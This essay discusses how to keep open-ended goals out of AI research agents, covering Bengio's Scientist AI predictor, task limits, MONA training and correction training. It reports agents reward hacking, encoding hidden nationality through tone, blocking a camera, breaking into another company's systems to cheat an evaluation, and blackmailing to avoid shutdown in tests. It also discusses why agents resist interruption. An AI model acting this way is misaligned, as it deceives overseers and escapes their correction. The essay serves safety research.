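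These examples are good evidence that competition removes people from fast decisions, but weaker evidence that it removes them from choosing goals. An air force gains speed by letting a drone aim, but gains nothing obvious by letting it choose which war to fight. An AI laboratory is different because, if its agents became better than its researchers at spotting promising problems, leaving the choice to people would make its research worse as well as slower. The rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues show that agents aren't yet that good, so a laboratory that handed over its research agenda today would probably fall behind.

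### Customers who want finished work

Most customers of AI companies don't do AI research, but many still want agents. Adobe, for example, uses Claude Code to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished changes. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. If the customer sets no deadline or budget, such an agent has an open-ended goal, even when the work is as routine as keeping prices up to date.

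Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a reason to expect this demand to outweigh the demand for research systems. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Public and private research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. The country spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. A company that does research also captures only part of the benefit, since others learn from it. Epoch AI concludes that AI companies will make more money by automating ordinary office work than by building highly capable research assistants.

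Epoch AI also expected ordinary jobs to be automated before research, because research takes more than reasoning. It judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. AI research has turned out to be easier to automate than this suggests, since it doesn't involve handling tissue samples and much of it is programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample from early 2026. An AI company also keeps more of the benefit from its own research than the average firm does, because it sells the improved model. But the point about where the money is doesn't depend on which jobs are automated first.

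Companies would very probably build agents with standing goals even if every research system remained a tool. Keeping open-ended goals out of research systems would not affect those agents. Because they run on general models, many could also do AI research if someone gave them access to the research infrastructure.

Keeping commercial agents away from the systems that train AI models should sacrifice little business. A retailer that wants correct prices, for example, has no use for an agent that trains models. The loss is greater where customers want an agent to learn on the job, because the notes and tools it collects make it more capable too. Sales of ordinary agents also speed up AI research indirectly. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable.

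### Reasons not to merge them

Mistakes by unsupervised agents can be expensive. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In the sessions that SALT-NLP collected, code written almost entirely by agents introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per thousand lines as code written by people. It also took about three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) per committed line. People may rely this heavily on agents for different kinds of projects, so that reliance may not fully explain these differences.

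How much a company cares about such mistakes depends partly on who pays for them. Suppose a human review costs $50 and prevents a one-in-10,000 chance of $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $100, so the review is worth it. If the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $10 and it will skip the review. Stricter liability would change that decision. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many agents failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

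These costs give companies a reason to check an AI's actions, but not necessarily to have people do the checking. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if machines check actions better than tired people do, a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to use machines.

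An automatic check needs something to check against, though. Anthropic's classifier checks whether an agent's action fits what the user wanted. It can identify full administrative control as excessive when the user asked the agent to arrange read-only access to billing data. If the agent had chosen its own objective, there would be no request to compare its actions with. Companies that rely on automatic oversight therefore have a practical reason to have people set the goals, or at least to prevent the agent being checked from setting them.

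Many customers also want software that behaves predictably. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams but left it optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review the change. The company planned to extend the default to large organisations later. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Narrow research systems have done well enough to weaken the case for letting AI choose goals. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose programs and keeps the ones that score best on an automatic test. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the design of chip circuits. Kirgis and colleagues list another example, in which agents beat the human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. The driverless-car company Nuro runs agents overnight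 to improve its evaluation scores, and staff review the results in the morning. In all these cases, people supply the score, and the agents spend most of the time searching while no one waits for them.

### When the separation is cheap

Having people choose the goals adds little delay when a job is long, its success is easy to measure, and mistakes or computing power limit progress more than human attention does. An engineer who wants faster training code can write the target and the correctness tests in an hour, and agents can then work for a week. Letting the agents choose the target would save less than 1% of the total time.

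Separating goal selection from capability improvement causes much more delay when there is no good score and each result changes the question. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a new model loses track of long tasks. The agents need ten minutes to run each experiment, and the researcher needs ten minutes to read the result and decide what to ask next. The agents are idle half the time, and if they become ten times faster, they will be idle for ten minutes out of every eleven. The researcher could nearly eliminate the waiting by letting them work for a day between meetings. But at ten minutes an experiment, the agents would choose what to ask next more than 140 times before the researcher checked their work, and some of those choices would amount to picking a new problem.

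## A predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

A researcher who has to read every result before the agents can continue will be tempted to let them choose the next question. This would be less risky if the system making suggestions had no preference about how people used them. Karnofsky hoped to achieve this by leaving out the line of the program that carries out the plan. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, hopes to achieve it through training. His Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build a system that could do much of the thinking in research without having goals.

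### An adviser for building more capable AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so designers can keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, can only output probabilities, and its training should leave it with no preference about how the world turns out.

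Bengio and colleagues think today's language models acquire goals in two ways. In pretraining, the models learn to continue text written by people, who want things and sometimes lie to get them. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs for their effects, such as pleasing the person who grades them. porby's proposal relied on pretraining being harmless, but Bengio and colleagues share Drexler's worry that a model without goals can still imitate people who have them.

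Bengio and colleagues think Scientist AI could help scientists with their research, check AI agents' actions before they take effect, and help people build superintelligent AI more safely. An untrusted agent doing this last kind of AI R&D might hide a back door in its code to serve its own goals. They would rather ask a system with no goals whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. They think people may need such an agent to defend themselves against a rogue system.

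### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a list of requirements and a mathematical safety argument. The central component is the Predictor, Q, which takes a context x and a statement y and outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true.

Suppose a team wants to know whether adding worked solutions to a small model's training data will raise its arithmetic accuracy by at least two percentage points. Before anyone trains the predictor, Q, a program has to convert all of Q's sources into two kinds of record. Direct measurements (such as the logged score of an earlier training run), the output of executed code and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a "communication act", which records only that a certain source said something at a certain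 time. A company's blog post about the benefits of worked solutions becomes "the company stated on its blog in March that worked solutions improve arithmetic", which is true even if the company was wrong.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, and each new page would make the problem worse. A predictor trained on converted records would only learn more about the people who make the claim.

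Whether worked solutions really help is a latent variable, an unobserved fact that could explain what people have written and measured. Q should weigh all the evidence about it by Bayes' rule. Let D be the full set of records and P₀ the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any of them. The target for training is the posterior

P(y | x, D) = P₀(y | x, D)

which is the prior updated on the records. The prior favours simple explanations.

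The calculation for the team's question might go as follows, with made-up numbers. At first it is equally likely that worked solutions help and that they don't. The company would have published its post with probability 0.9 if they help and 0.6 if they don't, since companies like to announce good news. The post therefore moves the odds only to 3 to 2. The logged run showed an improvement that is four times as likely if worked solutions help, which moves the odds to 6 to 1. If they help, the chance of gaining two points is 80%, and otherwise it is 10%. The answer is

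Q(y | x) = 6/7 × 0.8 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 0.7

A real question involves too many latent variables to average over, so a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes a few relevant ones and Q estimates their probabilities. If a record contains a claim, the Explainer has to include the truth of that claim as one of the variables. Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer doesn't need to be as trustworthy as the Predictor, because a misleading explanation still has to pass a neutral assessment.

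### From a prediction to an answer

Before deciding whether to release the 70% estimate, a scaffold around Q has to account for how the answer itself would affect the outcome. Suppose the team tunes promising runs more carefully, so that a forecast of q raises the chance of success to 0.7 + q/8. If the scaffold released 0.7, the true chance would become almost 0.79. The scaffold should look for a forecast that is still correct after its release. Here that forecast is 0.8, because 0.7 + 0.8/8 = 0.8. Some questions have several such forecasts, for example when forecasting a bank run can cause one. Choosing between them means choosing what happens, so Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to use explicit criteria that people have audited.

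Next comes the guardrail. People specify a harmful event H, such as "a model escapes the company's control this year". Q estimates the probability of H if the scaffold releases the answer and if it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld) ≥ α

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and α is a threshold that people choose. If releasing the forecast about worked solutions raises the estimated risk from 0.10% to 0.11%, the difference is about 0.1. With α at 0.2, the team gets its answer. A question about switching off the cluster's network restrictions might raise the risk to 0.2%. The difference would then be about 0.69, and the scaffold would return "noprediction" instead of a number. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the rule with a question about whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. Q gives the recipe a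 55% chance of working, but the scaffold returns no prediction because Q also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm.

The team now trains its model and finds out whether accuracy rose by two points. The team can include the result in the context of later questions, or add it to the records for training a future Predictor. But nobody may use it to reward or penalise the present Predictor for that advice.

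### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues call this last rule consequence invariance. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also wants to predict Brazil's results correctly. The footballer can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. Q cannot do this during training because the records it has to explain are fixed before training starts. The rule also forbids developers from comparing saved versions of Q by how well their forecasts turned out in use.

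Q can still learn to predict the consequences of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on these predictions. But training doesn't reward Q for causing one consequence rather than another. Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio compares the Predictor to a weather model, which has no stake in the weather it predicts.

The mathematical definition uses symmetry. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and let J(Q) be the training loss, which is zero only when Q matches the posterior. The loss is consequence-invariant if

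J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ

If developers rewarded a Predictor for bringing about one of two equally likely futures, swapping the two would change the loss, so the rule excludes such rewards.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what consequence invariance prevents with a number that moves one step up or down at a time. The published forecast partly determines the direction, so a Predictor could steer the number to +5 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above. Reflecting every future about zero leaves the probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant Predictor must therefore pull the number towards −5 on one side of zero as strongly as it pulls it towards +5 on the other, so it can't steer to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to zero, because the reflection doesn't move zero. The protection depends on which symmetries are available,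 and Bengio and colleagues haven't worked out how many there are in realistic cases.

The less formal version of the rule may matter more in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models (2023)* argues that training is more likely to instil the intended objective when that objective is prediction, because prediction is simple. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a defender of the 2025 paper describes a spectrum of training methods. At one end, developers would reward a system for a company's stock price over several years of continuous action. Today's reinforcement learning for language models is several steps down from that, and at the other end developers score systems only on their outputs. These methods are probably not equally likely to give a system goals that extend beyond its task.

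A company could still break the rule without noticing. If it trains ten Predictors over several years and keeps the design whose advice led to the best models, it is selecting for consequences, even though no single training run does. Choosing one Predictor out of ten can make an unwanted trait at most ten times as likely, which is weak pressure compared with millions of rewarded actions. But if each new design preserved what had made the last one successful, the pressure could build up.

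### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Training never reaches the ideal posterior exactly. A Predictor might answer almost every question well but underestimate harm in the very cases where that would let a harmful plan past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A, compared with never answering.

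Training partly depends on chance, including the random weights it starts from, so it could produce any of a vast number of Predictors. To limit the probability of a dangerous one, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar losses. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are still random. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Their safety theorem (number 5.26 in the paper) states that at every step t of training,

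Pr(the Predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C × R

For example, if no band has more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The bound holds because the chance of danger is at most C × R within every band, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. The theorem assumes that C is finite and that training can't produce Predictors that had no chance of occurring at random. It is useful only if C and R are both small, and the paper argues informally that they are.

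The argument about R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine that Q guards a mental-health chatbot and H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at first. Causing it might require Q to approve 100 harmful messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

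0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The number isn't very reassuring, because a network's mistakes often have a common cause. If one Predictor in 1,000 had learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, it might approve all 10,000 messages, and R would be at least 1/1,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic misunderstanding would tend to conflict with other evidence about the same subject, and training would penalise it. This is plausible for well-studied subjects, but less so for the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built yet.

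C should be small because consequence-invariant training does not specifically favour the dangerous Predictors. It might still favour them by accident if they share some feature that lowers the loss.

R is very hard to measure. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter mentions drawing random weights until the loss happens to be low, a method that nobody would consider safer than ordinary training. This method is the theorem's baseline, since R at low losses is the share of dangerous networks among the random draws that reach those losses. No one could make enough draws to find a capable network. Bengio and colleagues accept that they can't compute C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

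The theorem also covers only harms that require many mistakes or very large ones. In AI R&D, a single moderate mistake might be enough to cause harm. If Q wrongly judged a new post-training method safe, and the successor then worked for months on the basis of that judgement, the harm wouldn't depend on any further mistakes by Q. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power, but such mistakes are most likely on questions about new training methods.

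Even with a perfectly accurate Predictor, the guardrail could allow too much risk if it checked each answer separately. Each answer in the example about worked solutions multiplies the odds of H by about 1.1. If the effects compounded, 50 such answers would raise a 0.1% risk to about 10%, although each passed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore must also assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk below A if Q matched the posterior exactly. They suggest a risk budget for a whole series of answers, but leave its design to later work. Research projects need such a budget more than most uses do, because progress usually comes from many small improvements.

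### What remains unproved or unbuilt

The 2026 paper is a specification with a partial safety argument, and several important parts are missing.

- It lists what the conversion of sources into facts and claims has to achieve, but gives no working method. Bengio and colleagues want to train Q from random weights rather than start from an existing language model, so someone would have to convert an enormous amount of text first.
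- Its claims about accuracy concern what happens with ever more data and computing power. Exact Bayesian calculation is usually infeasible, and the paper doesn't estimate how close a Predictor of realistic size would come.
- Nobody has yet exhibited a training method that provably satisfies the mathematical definition of consequence invariance. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate answers to questions like "what would happen if you answered q?" is still an open problem.
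- A Predictor may represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a predictor of camera images, which only shows what the cameras will record even if somebody has tampered with them. People could ask Q about the facts behind the images, but Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem.
- The safety argument leaves out deliberate misuse, questions designed to fool Q, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents that use Q as a component.

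LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states some of these limits but also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor if C and R are small. The complete system still trades some usefulness for safety, because a stricter guardrail withholds more useful, harmless answers.

Experimental evidence is also thin. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, and it tested ordinary language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion weights while they processed a particular sentence. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance, called dropout, is common during training, so a model that notices it might tell training from use. A dangerous Predictor with this ability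 could behave well only during training, but the experiment doesn't show how likely that is.

None of the papers on the page reports results from a trained Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and test the main components at scale.

### Who chooses the experiments

Fornasiere and colleagues describe how a Scientist AI would treat two theories that fit all past observations equally well. It would average their predictions but would not start a research project to find out which theory was right, so someone else would have to decide to investigate.

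In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed choosing experiments by information gain, which is how much a result should reduce uncertainty about competing theories. The system would repeatedly draw a possible experiment, a theory and an outcome that the theory predicts. From these simulated cases, one network would learn to estimate the information gain and another to propose informative experiments, which people would carry out or simulate. The system could therefore design useful experiments without being rewarded for real results.

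But information gain can't determine what is worth knowing. In the example above, the probability that worked solutions help had reached 6/7, so an experiment that settled the question would yield about 0.59 bits. Settling a question with even odds, such as whether the model learns slightly faster from documents with blue headings, would yield a full bit. A system that ranked experiments purely by information gain would investigate the headings first. Someone still has to choose the research problem by deciding which uncertainties matter.

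A company would probably rank changes by how much they are predicted to improve its models instead. The scaffold would then resemble the program that Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed: Q would predict the outcome of each change, and people would supply the scoring function. The 2026 paper requires every choice outside Q to follow explicit, audited criteria. Scientist AI therefore moves goal selection from the learned weights into code and instructions that people can read and change.

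Putting the goal in a scaffold is an improvement because an auditor could see that the scaffold ranks changes by benchmark score and stops after 100 runs, whereas nobody can currently find a language model's goals by reading its weights. However, the auditor could also approve a scaffold that tries the change with the highest predicted score, trains a model and repeats forever. Its goal would be explicit but open-ended. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and they warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's.

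Their main protection against this is a second copy of Scientist AI that checks each question or answer for harm. They say it has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so it would have to match every more capable successor it helped to build. *AI Safety (2026)* treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system. In its example, an agentic scaffold proposes a software patch, and the Predictor can forecast what the patch would do. Separate verification and operational controls provide protection that doesn't depend on the forecast.

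A powerful search would also select for the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 changes to a training program is useless but gets an excellent forecast. A researcher who requests forecasts for 20 changes will probably never see one. A scaffold that searches through a million will find about 100, all of them near the top of the ranking. Running each promising change would expose most of these mistakes if the failures were easy to see.

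One critic in the LessWrong discussion thinks the 2025 paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The paper calls a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning, but the critic argues that a program that only classifies moves by quality could play just as well if someone made the moves it rated highest. The defender answers that an agent's outputs are selected to bring about an outcome even if people try to prevent it, while a truthful predictor's outputs don't depend on what people will do with them. Both have a point, because the critic is describing the whole system and the defender is describing only the Predictor.

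### Whether it could compete

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that such a system would lose to more active ones, because competitive AI may have to run experiments, use tools, look for information and adapt as it goes. Gwern makes a similar argument for agents. Bengio and colleagues answer that the system as a whole can do this while the Predictor stays neutral. A scaffold can search databases and run code, and people or other programs can carry out experiments. The results enter the Predictor only as information about the current question. If developers train a component to choose which tools to use, they should reward it for improving the accuracy of predictions, not for its effects on the world.

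The answer shows that a Scientist AI could take part in active research. It also addresses much of Gwern's argument, since the scaffold can choose each experiment after seeing the last result. It doesn't show that the system would do research as well as an agent rewarded for finishing long projects. Something must still turn the forecasts into a plan, notice when the plan is failing and write the next piece of code. If an ordinary coding agent does this work, the agent's goals become the problem again, and the Predictor serves as a guardrail.

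Another possible disadvantage is that the Predictor may need more computing power to match a more agentic system. Bengio and colleagues argue that the converted records contain everything a language model learns from, plus information about sources, so the Predictor need not be less capable in principle. They haven't tested this. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suspects that agency makes a system more useful for a given amount of computing power. If so, developers would need more computing power to reach a given level of ability with a less agentic system, and the extra power might itself make agency more likely. The commenter doesn't know which effect would be larger and suggests that it may take experiments to find out.

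A predictor's disadvantage could be small for some research questions. A company deciding which of 50 expensive training runs to pay for would benefit greatly from honest, well-calibrated forecasts, and waiting an hour for them would do almost no harm. A predictor would be less useful for work like fixing a crashed training job, where an agent can try a setting and see the result within minutes.

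If Predictors fell behind, the obvious remedy would be to let them act and train them on the results. Bengio and colleagues warn that their safety argument would then no longer apply, because this training brings back the pressure to select answers for their effects. A company could introduce that pressure with a small change, such as rewarding the Predictor whenever an experiment it recommended improved the next model. Its forecasts might become more useful at first, even as each reward trained it a little more to choose answers for their effect on what the researchers did next.

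## Limiting the goals of agents that do research

Most systems that do AI research today are agents, and developers have used reinforcement learning to make them better at finishing long tasks. A company that wants to keep open-ended goals out of its research therefore has to limit what these agents pursue. It can write limits into each task, train the agent to consider only short-term outcomes, or train it to accept correction.

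### Limits written into the task

Suppose a company gives an agent until Friday to raise a small model's accuracy on 1,000 unseen sums by two percentage points, using at most eight processors, and tells it to stop once it succeeds. Without a specified test, the agent would decide for itself what counts as better arithmetic. Without the deadline, it could keep trying for months if a two-point gain turned out to be impossible. Without the processor limit, it could rent 1,000 processors before Friday. Without the instruction to stop, it could reach the target on Wednesday and keep trying to raise the model's accuracy.

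An agent with limits like these can still do good research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 correct one fault in a model at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and tried to improve its scores on fixed benchmarks. Across ten faults, the agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, came up with weaker methods. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

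A company that gives agents only tasks with a fixed measure has to leave the rest of its research to people. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public benchmarks, and they cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement would let their errors through.

It also matters who enforces the limits. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats spending a budget, asking a supervisor for help and deciding when to stop as choices that an agent makes while pursuing its goal. That is a reasonable description of a capable agent, but a limit is much weaker if the agent decides when it applies. A scaffold that shuts the agent down at a fixed time works whatever the agent decides, although it may also end a 20-hour training run in its last hour. People will then be tempted to extend the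 deadline, and it will no longer limit the agent if they extend it every time.

A bounded task also gives an agent less reason to resist being stopped. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the chance of human override as an obstacle to nearly any goal that takes time. It allows that some agents may never consider this obstacle, such as one that stops optimising once its result is good enough. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each hour that someone halts the work, the chance of an interruption is 0.2% for a two-hour task but 99.98% for a year of continuous work. An agent with the year-long task has far more to gain from preventing interruptions.

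Somebody also has to decide what the agent does after it finishes its task. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes five layers of goals, from highest to lowest: fixed safety rules, the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, an improvement goal that the agent draws from experience, and the current task. Lower layers may narrow the higher ones but not override them. If the owner sets no new goal, the agent may adopt its own, provided it is measurable, reversible, and limited in time or budget, and needs no new permissions. Changing the mission requires the owner's approval.

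This design lets the agent choose some of its own problems while keeping each one small. But by default, an idle agent works on getting better at its mission. Each improvement task ends, and the agent starts another the next time it is idle, so the series has no set end. The actual limits are the overall budget and the ceiling on the agent's capability, which people have to approve.

### Narrow tasks and broad means

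A task can specify exactly when to stop without restricting the methods an agent uses to get there. The agent with the 1,000 sums could write better training data. It could also find the sums and train on them, edit the script that grades the answers, or have a stronger model answer in the small model's place. Any of these could raise the score by Friday on eight processors. A deadline can even make cheating more attractive. If honest improvement takes ten days and Friday is five days away, the agent can only succeed by cheating.

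Agents can take harmful actions without having an open-ended goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as one of two alignment problems behind several incidents in the summer of 2026. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) opens with a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

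Genewein and colleagues expect such behaviour whenever groups of agents get a goal, an automatic evaluator and a lot of computing power. If the standard approaches fail, the agents look for others, and the evaluator can fail to detect what they find if it was built mainly to assess behaviour its designers anticipated. A fixed measure is therefore safest for easy tasks, because on hard ones the agents search for longer and have more chances to find something the designers missed.

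### Rewarding one step at a time

A company could also restrict an agent to actions known to be safe. For an agent that manages a data centre's workload, engineers can set a safe range of settings and let the agent choose freely within it. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that this requires knowing which actions are risky, and that it works best where there are few ways to reach any given outcome. An agent that writes and runs its own code can reach an outcome in many ways. The paper proposes changing what training rewards, using a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA).

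Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

reward now + γ × (reward at the next step) + γ² × (reward at the step after) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action can score well because of what it makes possible ten steps later, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

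reward now + approval now

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to give it without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but their foresight comes from the overseer.

For example, an agent might write a test of arithmetic and then train a model to pass it. Suppose the overseer gives a thorough test 0.8 and an easy one 0.5, and the trained model will score 0.6 on the thorough test and 1.0 on the easy one. With γ = 1, the easy test gets 1.5 in total and the thorough one 1.4, so ordinary training favours the easy test, as it does for any γ above 0.75. MONA uses only the overseer's scores of 0.8 and 0.5, so it favours the thorough test. The overseer doesn't have to realise that an easy test would make the later score meaningless.

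Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent still gains from influencing its current reward and approval, so it might learn to write misleading explanations for the overseer. Bengio and colleagues' consequence invariance is stricter because it also excludes immediate rewards for effects on the world.

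### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

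In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model almost never triggered it, yet scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given the same finances, its summary for an English applicant was more critical than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

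The third was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned a reward, and the game ended when the camera detected this. An agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push both in. The MONA agent pushed in one box and finished, while agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera.

These results are good evidence that the method removes the incentive it targets. But the researchers designed each environment to contain a cheat that took several steps, and the language models' tasks had only two steps, while a research project may have thousands.

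In the loan task, the researchers also tried replacing the overseer's approval with the reward that a frozen model earned by finishing the task from that point. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible, not on how it turns out.

### Judging a step before its results

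MONA requires the overseer to grade an agent's proposal before its results are known, which is awkward for research, where people often run an experiment because they can't tell how it will turn out. If the agent proposes adding worked solutions to the training data, and testing the idea takes three weeks, the overseer grades the proposal before the run begins. The agent can use the result to choose its next step, but the result never changes the proposal's grade.

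The approval doesn't have to be very accurate. In the grid experiment, the researchers added random errors to the approval and could still get the agent to behave well without cheating, although with large errors it had to look more than one step ahead. Random errors partly cancel over many judgements. If an overseer identifies the better of two experiments only 60% of the time, a majority of 25 independent judgements will be right about 85% of the time. But errors that all overseers share don't cancel. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to teach a move like that.

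They suggest several ways to produce the approval. The safest is to ask whether the overseer could finish the task after the agent's step, but this excludes any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful the step would be if the agent continued the task. Since training can happen offline, a company could commission a research team or open a prediction market to judge a single step. However, more capable judges could also raise the approval for cheating. Traders in a market on the loan task, for example, might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict that it would lead to a high reward.

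After three weeks, the company will know whether the worked solutions helped, and will want to train on that result. If it does, it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research sessions, the judge could see how each session had turned out, so its verdicts would be unsuitable as MONA approval. Outcomes can also influence approval less directly, if overseers approve a certain kind of step because it has worked before, without knowing why.

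A compromise is to reward real results over the next M steps and use approval for everything after that. For example, a research agent might get credit for how a training run goes on its first day, while an overseer judges where the run is likely to lead. In the grid experiment, a larger M tended to improve performance but also made the camera trick more common.

An overseer can probably judge the incremental work that makes up most AI research, since people can follow the reasons for it. A developer using MONA would lose the ideas that work for reasons nobody can yet see, and a company competing on research speed may find that loss hard to accept. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they consider better monitoring enough. They think MONA will be more valuable once developers can no longer expect to detect cheating.

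MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep the steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate. In research, that could mean judging every change to a program instead of only the finished program, which would require many more approvals.

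### Training an agent to accept correction

Removing an incentive from reinforcement learning doesn't remove goals that a model has picked up elsewhere, for example from stories about AI in its pretraining data. Developers therefore also try to train a disposition to stay within instructions and let people intervene. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) proposes first making sure that an AI follows instructions where disobedience could do little harm, with the aim that its good behaviour continues where it could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely test this by giving a model a real opportunity to go rogue, so they depend on the training carrying over.

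Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training carry over. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, the model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

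| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

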